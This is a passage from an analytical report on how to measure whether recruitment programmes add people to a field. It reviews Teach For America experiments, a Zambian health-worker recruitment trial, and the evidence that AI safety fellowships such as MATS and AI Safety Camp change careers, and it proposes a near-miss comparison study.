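The third experiment took place while TFA was expanding with the help of a $50 million federal grant. *Impacts of the Teach For America Investing in Innovation Scale-Up* (Clark, Isenberg and colleagues, 2015) found no significant difference in either subject. Test scores were missing for 42% of the 3,724 students assigned, mostly because they left or their parents did not give consent. But scores were missing for a similar share of students with each kind of teacher, and the US government's What Works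 Clearinghouse accepted the results without reservations (*Impacts of the Teach for America Investing in Innovation scale-up*, 2018).

| | 2004 | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | 1–5 | 6–12 | Prekindergarten–5 |
| School years studied | 2001–03 | 2009–11 | 2012–13 |
| Students | Nearly 1,800 | 4,573 | 2,153 |
| Effect in mathematics (standard deviations) | +0.15 | +0.07 | +0.05 (not significant) |
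| Effect in reading | None significant | Not tested | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Comparison teachers' average experience | 10 years | 10 years | 14 years |
| Comparison teachers with traditional training | 64% | 59% | 85% |
| Comparison teachers from selective colleges | 2% | 23% | 40% |

The 2015 result is consistent with the earlier ones. Its 95% range for mathematics runs from about −0.05 to +0.15, so the true effect could be as large as in 2004. If TFA's advantage did shrink, one reason may be that its teachers were now being compared with more experienced and better-qualified colleagues, as the last three rows show. TFA's standards may also have fallen as it grew. Clark and colleagues saw no fall in recruits' grades or test scores, but the share of TFA teachers satisfied with the programme fell from 64% to 57% over three years. They did not separate the teachers TFA hired because of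 the expansion from those it would have hired anyway, so the result is an average and may not hold for the marginal recruit.

Subgroup results from 2015 are less reliable. In the youngest grades, students of TFA teachers scored 0.12 standard deviations higher in reading. This was the only significant result among ten subgroup comparisons, and that many comparisons would often produce a significant result by chance alone.

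Together, the experiments suggest that TFA teachers do somewhat better than their colleagues in mathematics and about as well in reading. The 2004 estimate for mathematics was an extra month of learning in a school year of about ten months, which is close to the invented recruits' 10% advantage. If another teacher would have filled every post, students gain about a month of learning in mathematics and nothing measurable in reading. A much larger benefit would have to come from posts that would otherwise have stood empty. The experiments cannot measure that benefit because every class in them had a teacher.

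They also do not directly compare a TFA teacher with the person the school would have hired instead. Decker and colleagues recognised that the choice of comparison was open to debate. Without TFA, a school would probably have hired another beginner, so they also compared TFA teachers in their first three years with other teachers at the same stage. In this comparison, the TFA teachers' advantage in mathematics rose to 0.26 standard deviations. But only 18 teachers in their survey were beginners from outside TFA. More than half of them had never practised teaching before they started, and about half held only temporary or emergency certificates.

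Even these beginners may be better than the person the school would have hired instead of the TFA teacher. A school that has already hired its three best applicants would have to hire the fourth if it couldn't get a TFA teacher, and the fourth could be much weaker. In that case the experiments understate TFA's advantage. They could also overstate it, because the 2013 study left out comparison teachers from other highly selective programmes, and a teacher from one of those programmes might have taken the job.

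### Disputes over turnover and placement

TFA asks for only two years, and critics including Linda Darling-Hammond and Diane Ravitch argue that its teachers tend to leave before they have enough experience to teach well. Suppose a recruit does 1.1 units of work a year for two years, while the person they displaced would have done 1.0 a year and stayed. The recruit does 0.2 units more over the two years. If the school then loses more than 0.2 units of work while finding and settling in a replacement, it would have done better to hire the other person.

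TFA teachers expect to leave sooner. In the 2004 survey, 11% of them planned to teach for as long as they could or until retirement, compared with 69% of the other new teachers. In 2015, 87.5% of TFA teachers did not intend to spend the rest of their careers in the classroom, compared with 26% of the comparison group. That group was mostly veterans, so it excluded many people who had disliked the job and quit.

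Decker and colleagues replied that poor schools lose many teachers anyway, so they saw no strong reason to expect TFA teachers to leave at a higher rate than other beginners. The reply is weak because their own survey results are such a reason. They found no difference in departures, but only within a single school year, when most TFA teachers were still bound by their commitment.

The 2013 experiment by Clark and colleagues provides better evidence. It compared TFA teachers in their first three years with secondary mathematics teachers from other routes who had more than three years' experience, and the TFA teachers' students still scored 0.07 standard deviations higher. A school that replaced one TFA beginner with another every two years could therefore expect better mathematics results than if it kept an experienced teacher from another route. This assumes that TFA can always supply the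 next beginner, and it leaves out the cost of repeated hiring. The result also applies only to secondary mathematics. In the 2015 study of younger children, TFA teachers did no better than colleagues who averaged 14 years' experience.

Turnover also limits the harm to the displaced person. When a TFA teacher leaves after two years, the post opens again, and the person who missed out may get it if they have not found other work. Where there is a real shortage, though, the teacher's departure leaves the school short of a teacher again.

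Critics also object to TFA placing teachers in districts that have no shortage. Some see such programmes as a loophole that lets under-trained people teach because schools cannot find anyone else, and that justification does not apply where trained applicants are available. A district that lays off teachers and hires TFA recruits for similar posts probably belongs in the top row of the table of ten posts.

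One defence of TFA is that it works in schools that struggle to recruit. Decker and colleagues describe the schools in their study as facing substantial shortages, and the number of new teachers there on emergency certificates supports this.

The evidence is weaker for the later expansion. In 2012–13, 84% of new TFA teachers went to schools where at least 60% of students qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, but schools with many poor children don't necessarily have empty posts. About 36% of the teachers TFA recruited in the first two years of the expansion taught prekindergarten to grade 5, which may be easier to staff than secondary mathematics. In the schools that Clark and colleagues studied, most of the other teachers had traditional training and long experience, so TFA may have been displacing qualified applicants more often than in 2004. However, schools could take part only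 if they had both TFA and other teachers in the same grade, so those with the worst shortages may not have qualified.

### Changing who fills the posts

A programme that adds nobody to a profession can still be worthwhile if it puts better people into a fixed number of posts. The strongest evidence comes from Zambia. In 2010 the government there created the job of community health assistant, who would visit households in remote areas and refer people to clinics. It planned to hire two assistants in each of 167 communities, so a more attractive advertisement could not increase the number of posts.

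Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, varied the recruitment posters between districts. In some districts the poster read "Want to serve your community?" and described local health staff as the assistants' colleagues. In the others it advertised the job as a way to "boost your career", listed promotion to posts such as nurse or doctor, and named medical experts as colleagues. The application requirements were the same in all districts.

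Health officials worried that the career poster would attract capable people who cared less about their neighbours. The average applicant it attracted was indeed more talented but less prosocial, meaning less motivated to help others. But the most talented applicants were equally prosocial under both posters. Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that very able people have other options, so they are likely to apply for a job in a remote village only if they care about the work. The selection panels gave most weight to talent, so the career poster produced recruits who were more able and just as prosocial. Panels that chose at random from the same applicants might well have hired less prosocial people.

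The researchers then had to rule out that the recruits worked harder only because they hoped for promotion. All the recruits received the same information about careers when they joined, and they trained together for a year. By the end, the two groups gave similar answers about how important career benefits were to them, so later differences in their work probably came from who had applied and been hired.

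Assistants from the districts with the career poster made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In their areas, 30% more women gave birth at health centres, 24% more children had health checks, and the share of children under five who were underweight was 25% lower. The evidence comes from the assistants' mobile-phone reports, clinic records and a household survey, so the assistants probably did more work rather than just reporting more. But the drive covered only 48 districts in total, and a chance difference between the two groups of districts could affect all three sources.

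The poster had less effect on the assistants' careers. By 2019, five of the original 307 had applied for higher professional training, and three had obtained places and study leave. James Wintrup (2021) cited the experiment as an example of the harm that randomised trials can do. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues replied that his criticism rests on misunderstandings.

Zambia's overall gain depends on what the more able recruits would otherwise have done. If some would have taught in village schools, those schools lost able teachers to the clinics. In remote communities with few professional jobs, that loss may have been small.

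Pay can also change who applies. According to Ashraf and colleagues, an experiment with salaries for government jobs in Mexico (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) found that higher pay attracted better-qualified candidates who were no less prosocial. But higher pay costs more than a new recruitment poster, and it doesn't always attract suitable people. Deserranno (2019) found that prosocial candidates were less likely to apply for a non-profit job combining sales and health promotion when people expected to earn more from it. Rothstein's simulations (2015) suggest that bonuses would have only a small effect on who teaches in America.

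### What to ask employers

An evaluator who has estimated how many recruits are additional entrants still needs information from their employers. The most useful figure is how long comparable posts stayed vacant before the programme began, or stay vacant now at similar employers without it. A recruit's start date is much less useful, since the employer may have stopped looking once the programme offered someone. It also helps to know why a post was empty, because some employers have no applicants, while others, perhaps including some AI safety organisations, would rather wait than hire someone they consider too weak.

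The employer should also say who its second choice was and whether it would have hired that person. This is another self-reported counterfactual, and an employer that wants more recruits from the programme has a reason to call them irreplaceable. A ranked shortlist written before the recruit accepted is much better evidence. The evaluator can then find out what the second choice did next. If she filled a long-vacant post in a neighbouring district, the recruit has still added a teacher, though not at the school that hired the recruit.

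Finally, the evaluator should check whether headcount rose, because the number of posts is not always fixed. An employer that meets two excellent candidates may find the money to hire both. The evaluator should measure how payrolls and budgets changed from before the programme to after it, and compare this with the change at similar employers that took no recruits.

Such comparisons can be misleading when the employers recruit from the same pool. Suppose ten schools take programme recruits, and five applicants those schools turn away fill empty posts at ten comparison schools nearby. The programme has then raised staff numbers at the comparison schools, which makes its effect look smaller than it is. Comparing whole districts that rarely share applicants avoids most of this problem.

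## What AI safety programmes have measured

Researchers have used comparison groups to study military bonuses, TFA and teaching scholarships, but apparently not any of the main AI safety programmes. In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited the public claims of 17 of these programmes, including MATS, AI Safety Camp (which forms teams for short research projects) and BlueDot Impact (which runs introductory courses). Every programme that discussed what its participants would have done without it relied on asking them.

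| What the programme had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its main figure | 2 |

The auditor used AI to search for the figures and checked each one against the programme's own page, but the audit may have excluded some older documents. BlueDot now says that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months, but it does not define such a role. It was more careful about an earlier course. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that staff read the applications of the 342 people they had admitted and estimated that 18 of them (5%) already worked on AI safety. Staff later searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs to see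 how many were working on it by then.

A count like this has a clear denominator, but it measures the course's effect only if the share would have stayed at 5% without the course. If 25% of participants worked on AI safety two years later, the 20-point rise would include everyone who would have entered the field in that time anyway.

ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps and was not one of the 17, published its own impact assessment in response to the audit. Its staff chose their outcome measures before surveying alumni, reported the response rate, tried to allow for people who did not answer and gave a full cost per outcome. They plan to add a comparison group for the next cohort, but had none for this assessment, so they do not know what share of participants entered the field because of the bootcamp. A bootcamp costs about €30,000 for 20 people, or €1,500 each, so each additional entrant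 costs about €15,000 if that share is one in ten and €75,000 if it is one in fifty.

Some evaluators have assumed the share instead. Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) estimates that a $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, was about 170 times as cost-effective as paying a scientist to do safety research. The estimate assumes that the event slightly changed what many guests worked on for years afterwards. The paper bases the size of that change on practitioners' stated beliefs, adjusted to be consistent. It acknowledges in a footnote that this method is not robust and recommends comparing participants' research records with those of a control group.

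### What MATS alumni reported

MATS has published more about its alumni than most programmes. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

The 46% response rate implies that there were about 157 alumni. Of those who replied, 56 were in the field, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other alumni were, to 90%, if all of them were. But a separate count suggests that the respondents were fairly typical. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* used more than 600 public profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. That result is preliminary, and its compiler judged the profiles by eye without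 a formal definition of AI safety work.

Neither figure shows how many alumni would have been in the field anyway. For that, MATS relied on alumni's own accounts of their publications. It reports that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. If that means 78% of the roughly 49 respondents who had published alignment research, about 38 people gave one of those two answers. It can't mean 78% of all 72 respondents, because that would be 56 people, more than had published.

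Combining the "possibly" and "probably" answers hides most of the useful information. Suppose "possibly" means a 20% chance that the publication depended on MATS, and "probably" means 75%. If 30 of the 38 people said "possibly" and eight said "probably", MATS would be responsible for about 12 publications. If those numbers were reversed, it would be responsible for about 24.

Publications are also a poor measure of how many people entered the field. The most common kind was a post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers share their work. MATS may have led someone to write a post who would have entered the field anyway, and people who entered because of MATS may have published nothing.

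The survey also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. The auditor saw this as a sign that MATS may be selecting people who would have gone into alignment research anyway. That is a reasonable suspicion, but willingness to work unpaid doesn't show that someone had another way into the field. A physicist with savings might gladly attend MATS unpaid for ten weeks and still be unable to find a mentor elsewhere. The other 70% may simply have needed the money for living costs.

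MATS says it is preparing a new impact analysis. A set of unsigned working analyses, apparently from MATS (2026), includes a survey from the third quarter of 2025 with 123 respondents. It would be unwise to rely on its figures, because the table of results by cohort shows 83% to 100% of respondents at AI safety organisations, while the text below it gives 50% to 80% or more. According to the analyses, engaged and successful alumni were also more likely to reply, so the results are an upper bound on MATS's effect.

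The same set has more useful data on people who apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Among the 188 applicants whom mentors ranked as possible fellows, 86 (46%) had. Like many of the Army's failed applicants, many people whom MATS turns down evidently keep trying, so the rejection may only have delayed their entry.

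### The outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is the only one of the 17 programmes that has commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Its annual budget of $60,000 to $300,000 is also among the smallest. The auditor thought that programmes with more money tended to publish less detail. MATS's leaders replied that the camp probably commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise funds, and that richer programmes didn't need to do the same.

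In the assessment, which Arb Research published in January 2024, Holton and Yagudin tried to estimate how many participants became AI safety researchers but would not have done so without the camp. They looked up the publications of 101 people from three online camps. Twenty-one had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting the camp project and work that followed from it. Holton and Yagudin then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9%, whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

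Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from every camp, but only 24 of the 249 replied. Four of these (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them along a path they were already on. If the camp wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the share would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin thought the 7.9% was the most reasonable of these figures and settled on a range of 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence.

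To estimate costs, they assumed 100 participants a year.

| Annual budget | Cost per additional researcher at 5% | Cost per additional researcher at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

The summary gives "$12–30K", but the full range of results is $6,000 to $60,000. The camp looks inexpensive even at $60,000, since Holton and Yagudin estimate that funding an AI safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. But the camp's figures leave out participants' own time and any training they needed afterwards.

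Holton and Yagudin warn that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so someone who starts publishing after it may not have needed it. The sample is also so small that, even if they judged all eight careers correctly, the data are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

The method can also miss people the camp added to the field. It excludes experienced machine-learning researchers, some of whom may have moved into safety because of the camp. It counts only people who publish, so it leaves out anyone who went into policy work without publishing.

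The assessors were not fully independent either. Both of Arb's directors had attended the camp, and they and the organisers commented on a draft. One of the directors appears in the assessment as a typical researcher the camp produced. However, Holton had expected virtually everyone to be headed for AI safety anyway, and was surprised by how many people seemed to owe their position to the camp. The 5–10% figure is best treated as an informed guess, though most other programmes haven't offered even that.

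### Asking people who are already in the field

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds MATS, BlueDot and many other programmes. Asya Bergal, who works on these grants, argues that recruiting people is very effective and that too few people want to do it. She reasons that persuading an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety may do more good than spending the same time on the work yourself. Her argument depends on whether programmes can change people's careers, and part of her evidence that they can is a survey Coefficient Giving ran in 2023.

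The survey covered 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, such as those from AI, or seemed relatively likely to. When asked for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team funded. University groups came up most often (25%), followed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (20%) and the EAG and EAGx conferences (12%). Respondents at least came up with these names themselves, without a list to choose from.

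But the survey cannot show how many people these programmes added to the field. All its respondents were in the field or close to it, so it leaves out people who joined a university group and then went into other careers. A survey of TFA alumni would have the same problem if it included only those who still teach. People who did enter the field may also remember a group as important even if they would have ended up in the same job without it.

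An influence can also be important because it brings someone into the field sooner. Bergal quotes a supporter of her argument who had received a Coefficient Giving grant and a fellowship in AI governance. This person would probably have entered the field anyway, but the grant and fellowship made them useful much faster. They could truthfully name both as major influences even if neither increased the number of people in the field today.

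### The nearest thing to a comparison group

Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) came closer to measuring an effect in a study of EAGx conferences. These are for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to help others. Many people have entered AI safety through this movement. Fodor and Tidmarsh surveyed attendees and non-attendees and compared how the two groups changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences.

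Suppose attendees average four hours a week on AI safety before a conference and seven some months later, while the comparison group goes from two to four. The attendees' time rose by three hours and the others' by two, so the method estimates that the conference added one hour a week. This accounts for attendees being more interested from the start, but not for the possibility that their interest was already about to grow faster. Someone who has just decided to change career may well register for a conference for that reason, and might have spent more time on AI safety even without attending.

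The conferences select from people who apply, so Fodor and Tidmarsh could have compared admitted applicants with rejected ones, but they did not. Even that comparison would be weak evidence about the effect of a ten-week fellowship, because a conference lasts only a few days.

### How self-reports go wrong

Without comparison groups, most of the evidence comes from participants' own views of what would have happened otherwise, which can easily exaggerate a programme's effect. Alumni often like the people who ran it and may want their help later. They also know the route they took much better than the ones they might have taken instead. A fellow who got a job through a MATS mentor may be right that she would not have met that mentor otherwise, but still wrong to think she would have stayed out of the field. She might have applied again six months later or found another fellowship. In the dataset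 of 600 profiles, more than 10% of fellows did a second fellowship, so some people do have other routes.

Self-reports can also understate an effect. One of the people Bergal describes made friends through a university group, argued with them about AI safety, and applied for a fellowship because someone from the group told her to. Someone with that history might credit her friends and forget that she met them through the group. After five years in the field, people may also feel they were always going to end up there, because their interest in the work now seems like part of their character.

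Alumni surveys can also miss harm that a programme did. One respondent told MATS that the programme had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement. Any others who felt the same and went back to their old jobs would have had little reason to fill in a survey.

Adding up self-reports from different programmes can also be misleading, because several programmes can claim the same result. One respondent to the MATS survey said that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, would not exist without MATS. AI Safety Camp's organisers also list two founders of Apollo among their alumni. Both programmes may have been necessary, but a funder who credited each with a new organisation would count Apollo twice.

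### What the programmes say in reply

MATS's leaders say its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to find only people who would never have got there otherwise. Earlier entry may help the field as much as additional entrants do. If 100 fellows each start work six months sooner, the field gains 50 years of work, while 20 additional entrants who each stay for two years would add 40.

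The evidence for this claim is thin. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. None of the 17 programmes has published a comparison of how quickly its participants and rejected applicants found their first job in the field. MATS's leaders argue that a strong applicant with a full-time offer from a safety organisation would take the job, since it would carry more prestige than a fellowship. This suggests that most fellows had no such offer when they started, but some might have had one by the end of the year.

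Selection may help employers even if it adds nobody to the field. In summer 2026 about 2,200 people applied to MATS for roughly 120 places. An organisation that hires from those 120 has far fewer people to assess, and the volunteer mentors can spend their time on promising researchers. But if this is the main benefit, a programme could provide much of it without paying for three months of research, by sharing its shortlist with employers with the applicants' permission. Hiring managers could estimate how much time the selection saves them.

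Programme staff also argue that a count of placements misses their most important results. Someone at ML4Good says a bootcamp of 15 people is mostly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Apollo shows why staff might think so. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had been preparing for AI safety work since his first week at university in 2015 and already had a grant to do it when he joined MATS in 2023, so he was almost certainly not an additional entrant. But if Apollo would not exist without MATS, as the survey respondent said, then MATS deserves credit for a research organisation that a count of additional entrants would leave out.

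The auditor replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible for getting a job, but less so for starting an organisation, which may depend on meeting a particular co-founder or funder. Predictions about founders are not much use as evidence. After the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors told MATS that 16% of the scholars they evaluated could found an AI safety organisation within a year. It would be more informative to know how many did, and whether they had planned to before the programme.

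MATS's leaders say that Coefficient Giving has investigated the programme's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. They suspect that Coefficient Giving's staff can judge this impact better than an outside evaluator, because doing so requires detailed knowledge of AI safety research. Such knowledge matters for judging the quality of a paper or a new organisation, but much less for finding out whether people who narrowly missed a place now work in the field. The unpublished investigations may have compared those people with participants, but outsiders cannot check.

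### Researchers, mentors or posts

The value of an additional entrant depends partly on whether employers would otherwise leave the work undone. People in the field disagree on this. Some who run fellowships say that leading organisations compete fiercely for a small pool of qualified, productive people who know the subject. Others say that research jobs already attract far more good applicants than there are places.

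Both could be right if the shortage is of experienced people. Weronika Żurek's review of talent constraints found that the field is short of senior mentors, grantmakers and people who can run organisations or build up the field. She also estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, about five times as many as MATS trained in its first four years. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* similarly argues that most programmes select and train researchers, although other roles are more neglected. Its author thinks leaders of AI safety organisations broadly agree, but admits to having spoken to very few.

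Coefficient Giving's priorities also suggest a shortage of people to run recruitment programmes. Bergal thinks that many of the people leading technical and policy organisations are now hiring would do more good by founding or helping to run such programmes. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, was looking for a chief executive when she wrote. But she is encouraging people to do this work and her team pays for much of it, so she is hardly a neutral judge of where the shortage is.

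MATS's 2024 alumni survey provides some evidence that jobs are scarce. In it, 39% said that job recommendations would help them. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and had begun to doubt that they would contribute much to the field. The 29% who were doing independent research may have preferred to work that way, but some may have been unable to find an employer. However, 64% of those who had got past a first interview and gave details had accepted a job. The survey took place before the number of fellows grew so much.

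Interviews with employers could help settle the matter. MATS has interviewed AI safety organisations about the people they need, but it describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It also chose which organisations to include, and it has an interest in the answer because it supplies junior researchers. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, but only seven were with leaders of organisations and people who work on recruitment. The other 18 were with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. If experienced people are struggling to get in, the field's shortage of senior staff may be due as much to how organisations hire as to the number of candidates.

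None of this replaces figures on how long jobs stay open or how many suitable people apply for each one, which apparently nobody has published for the field as a whole. A lack of money may limit the field more than a lack of researchers. Holton and Yagudin point out that many open questions in AI safety have no funded researcher working on them, which could mean that the field lacks researchers or that it lacks the money to pay them. If it lacks money, a new independent researcher who wins an $80,000 grant may receive money that would otherwise have gone to another researcher, even though neither of them has applied for a job.

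## Applying the evidence to AI safety recruitment

AI safety programmes have no comparison groups of their own, and there is little reason to expect TFA's result to hold for them. TFA added about 43 people to education for every 100 borderline applicants who served, but an AI safety fellowship recruits different people into a different job market. Some of these differences would make the number of researchers added per 100 fellows lower than 43, while others would make it higher.

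### How AI safety differs

| Condition | US military | TFA | AI safety fellowships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the pool | Most young adults who meet the entry standards | About 50,000 applicants in 2011–12 | About 2,200 applicants for one MATS round |
| Interest beforehand | Often slight | Strong enough to apply for a teaching job | Usually strong; about a quarter of MATS applicants had applied before |
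| Other routes in | Other services, or a second attempt | Other training routes, private schools | Other fellowships, direct hiring, independent research |
| Number of posts | Set by Congress | Mostly set by school budgets | Probably growing, but limited by grants and company budgets |
| Commitment | Commonly two to four years | Two years | Ten to twelve weeks at MATS, with an extension for some fellows |
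| Differences between recruits' work | Most studies separate only high- and lower-quality recruits | Modest, judging by test scores | Very large, according to many people in the field |

A fellowship probably adds fewer people to AI safety than its placement rate implies, because applicants already have a strong interest in the field and many other ways into it. Someone who has read about AI safety for two years and applied to three other fellowships may well enter the field without this one.

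The closest comparison for AI safety is with what TFA's alumni did after their service ended, because TFA's commitment is much longer than that of MATS. TFA's recruits work as teachers during the programme, so anyone it attracts counts as a teacher for up to two years. MATS's main programme lasts 12 weeks at most. Some fellows then continue their research in an extension phase, but they still have to find a job in the field afterwards. The first-year figure of 65 additional teachers for every 100 people drawn into TFA therefore has no direct counterpart in AI safety.

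Growth in the number of posts could make a fellowship more valuable than TFA, because a new researcher need not take anyone's place. But the pool of applicants is small, so programmes compete for many of the same people. A fellowship that raises its stipend may get stronger fellows only by drawing them away from another fellowship.

A headcount is less informative when people's contributions are very unequal, but if people are weighted by importance, the estimates can depend heavily on the weights. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 cost model counts one professor as ten research scientists and one engineer as a tenth of a scientist. When the model adds these weights, the estimated benefit of the NeurIPS social event rises from 180 adjusted years of research to 400, while that of a prize competition falls from 120 to 45. An evaluator can guard against this by reporting the unweighted count first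 and choosing any weights before seeing the results.

### What carries over

An earlier finding can support a method for studying AI safety programmes, the likely direction of an effect, or a numerical estimate. The table shows which of these each main finding supports.

| Earlier finding | Method | Direction | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters ease off as they approach their quotas | Record how many places were available, since 60 places produce 60 fellows however many people wanted to come | – | No |
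| Army bonuses moved more people between jobs than into the Army | Count the whole field | A higher stipend at one programme probably draws people from others | No |
| Military advertising may have to pass a threshold | Test more than one level of spending | Uncertain | No |
| Small loans and grants affected only TFA's neediest applicants | Vary the offer at random | Money for moving costs probably matters most to people short of cash | No |
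| The number of additional teachers fell over three years | Trace people who did not join, and keep tracing them | The number of additional entrants probably falls with time | No |
| Serving in TFA kept borderline applicants in education | Compare people on either side of the admission line | Fellowships may add people too, but this is weak evidence | No |
| Many people who failed the Army's test took it again | Use first scores, and wait before counting | Some rejected applicants enter later | No |
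| Maryland's school courses produced extra teachers | Compare whole schools or universities | Reaching people early can add entrants | No |

The last column has no numbers, even where the figures for two professions match. At least 85% of the recruits who would receive the Army's larger bonus would have enlisted anyway, and 85% of trainees in the worked example of England's bursaries would have trained anyway. Both figures describe what happens when a programme increases a payment it already offers. A fellowship might use them to guess whether to raise its stipend from $6,000 to $7,000 a month, but not to predict what would happen if it closed.

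### Near misses for research grants

Grants for young scientists resemble AI safety fellowships more closely than military or teaching programmes do. The applicants already do research, a panel scores them, and many good ones narrowly miss out. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch scheme that gives recent PhDs €250,000. The scheme has a strict score cut-off, so they compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each contest with the two highest-ranked losers.

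Of these narrow winners, 26% later won a larger mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the near misses. Ten to sixteen years after the first contest, 28% of the winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the near misses. However, Bol and colleagues found no evidence that winning increased the number of papers the winners published or how often those papers were cited. Part of the gap in mid-career grants arose because only 40% of the near misses applied for one, compared with 59% of the winners. Too few near misses had left academia or moved abroad to explain their lower application rate.

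The result of such a study therefore depends on which outcome it measures. An evaluator who counted later grants would conclude that the first grant transformed careers, while one who counted people still working in academia might find almost no effect. Similarly, a fellowship that reports how many alumni win further funding could appear to have a large effect even if it barely changes how many people work in the field.

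The Dutch result also shows a weakness in comparing winners with near misses. Rejection may discourage people who would have carried on if the programme had never existed, and the comparison would then make that harm look like a benefit of the programme. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came. This would take an AI safety programme almost no effort, and it might keep some good people in the field.

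Rejection can push people out of a profession. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) followed 561 young scientists who narrowly won a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 623 who narrowly missed one. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH's grant system over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points. Some of those who disappeared presumably continued in science with other funding, just as someone who stops applying to MATS may still be working on AI safety.

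Among the scientists who remained, 16.1% of the near misses' papers in the first five years were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. Wang and colleagues argue that the setback itself improved the near misses' work. But a later replication, covering 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America, suggests that rejected scientists were more likely to reapply if their work was already going well. Comparing only those who stay can therefore make rejection seem to improve people's work. An AI safety study should count everyone who applied, including those who left the field.

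The replication also shows that a result can be much smaller in a new setting. Across its programmes, 26% of scientists who won an early grant later won another, compared with 15% of those who did not. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point gap therefore came from differences between the applicants, and the remaining 2-point gap was far smaller than the 16-point gap in the Netherlands.

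A small programme can track the applicants it rejects. *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* reports that 47 of 65 participants in a training programme for medical researchers (72%) later won NIH funding, compared with 105 of 180 unsuccessful applicants (58%). However, the comparison isn't limited to unsuccessful applicants who came close to being accepted. It also includes only people who were still doing this kind of research, so it cannot show whether the programme kept anyone in the profession.

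### Setting up a study

The auditor of the 17 AI safety programmes proposes a similar study using the programmes' existing records. Most of the programmes score their applicants and turn down far more than they accept. The study would compare people who were only just admitted with applicants whose scores fell just below the level at which most people got in.

Before looking up anyone's career, the researchers need a definition of AI safety work that they could apply to a stranger's CV. It might cover full-time paid work at a list of organisations and teams, along with independent research on a grant. It also needs rules for unclear cases. For example, two engineers at an AI company may both say they work on safety, though one tests models for dangerous behaviour and the other makes them more capable.

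The auditor suggests counting who works full time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary outcome. Measuring from the decision gives fellows and near misses the same amount of time. Counting at 6 and 36 months as well would be better. If the fellows are ahead at 6 months but the near misses have caught up by 36, the programme has mostly brought people into the field sooner, which MATS's leaders say is their main aim.

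Those leaders object that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear after a fellowship, and that the field may have only a few years before AI becomes dangerously capable. A study of past applicants avoids most of this delay, because by October 2026, 18 months had passed for everyone who received a decision before April 2025. But these applicants had fewer other fellowships to turn to, so the programme may have mattered more to them than it does to applicants now.

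The researchers should then publish the definitions, dates and planned calculations where nobody can quietly change them, and commit to publishing the result. Otherwise a programme could run the analysis in private and release it only if the result was favourable. An outside researcher should receive the full list of applicants before anyone calculates an effect, because selectively dropping a few applicants from a small study could change its conclusion.

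Applicants supplied their details to get a place, so studying their careers years later is a new use of the data. The auditor says programmes would need either fresh consent or a documented assessment of their legitimate interest in the research, and should remove names before the analysis. Asking for consent could make the comparison unreliable if people who left the field ignore the email. Future application forms could ask for consent to this research. Kairos, one of the organisations in the audit, is building a database of participants and job applicants who have agreed to share their information, which would make later studies easier.

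### Finding the admission line

A programme may not have a single cutoff score. At MATS, for example, mentors choose their own fellows, so there may be no single ranking of all applicants. Researchers could instead compare people within each mentor's shortlist. If a mentor ranks five people and has two places, the second and third are a reasonable comparison, because they are ranked next to each other but only the second gets a place. The comparison would stay within each list because a popular mentor's third choice may be a stronger applicant than a little-known mentor's first.

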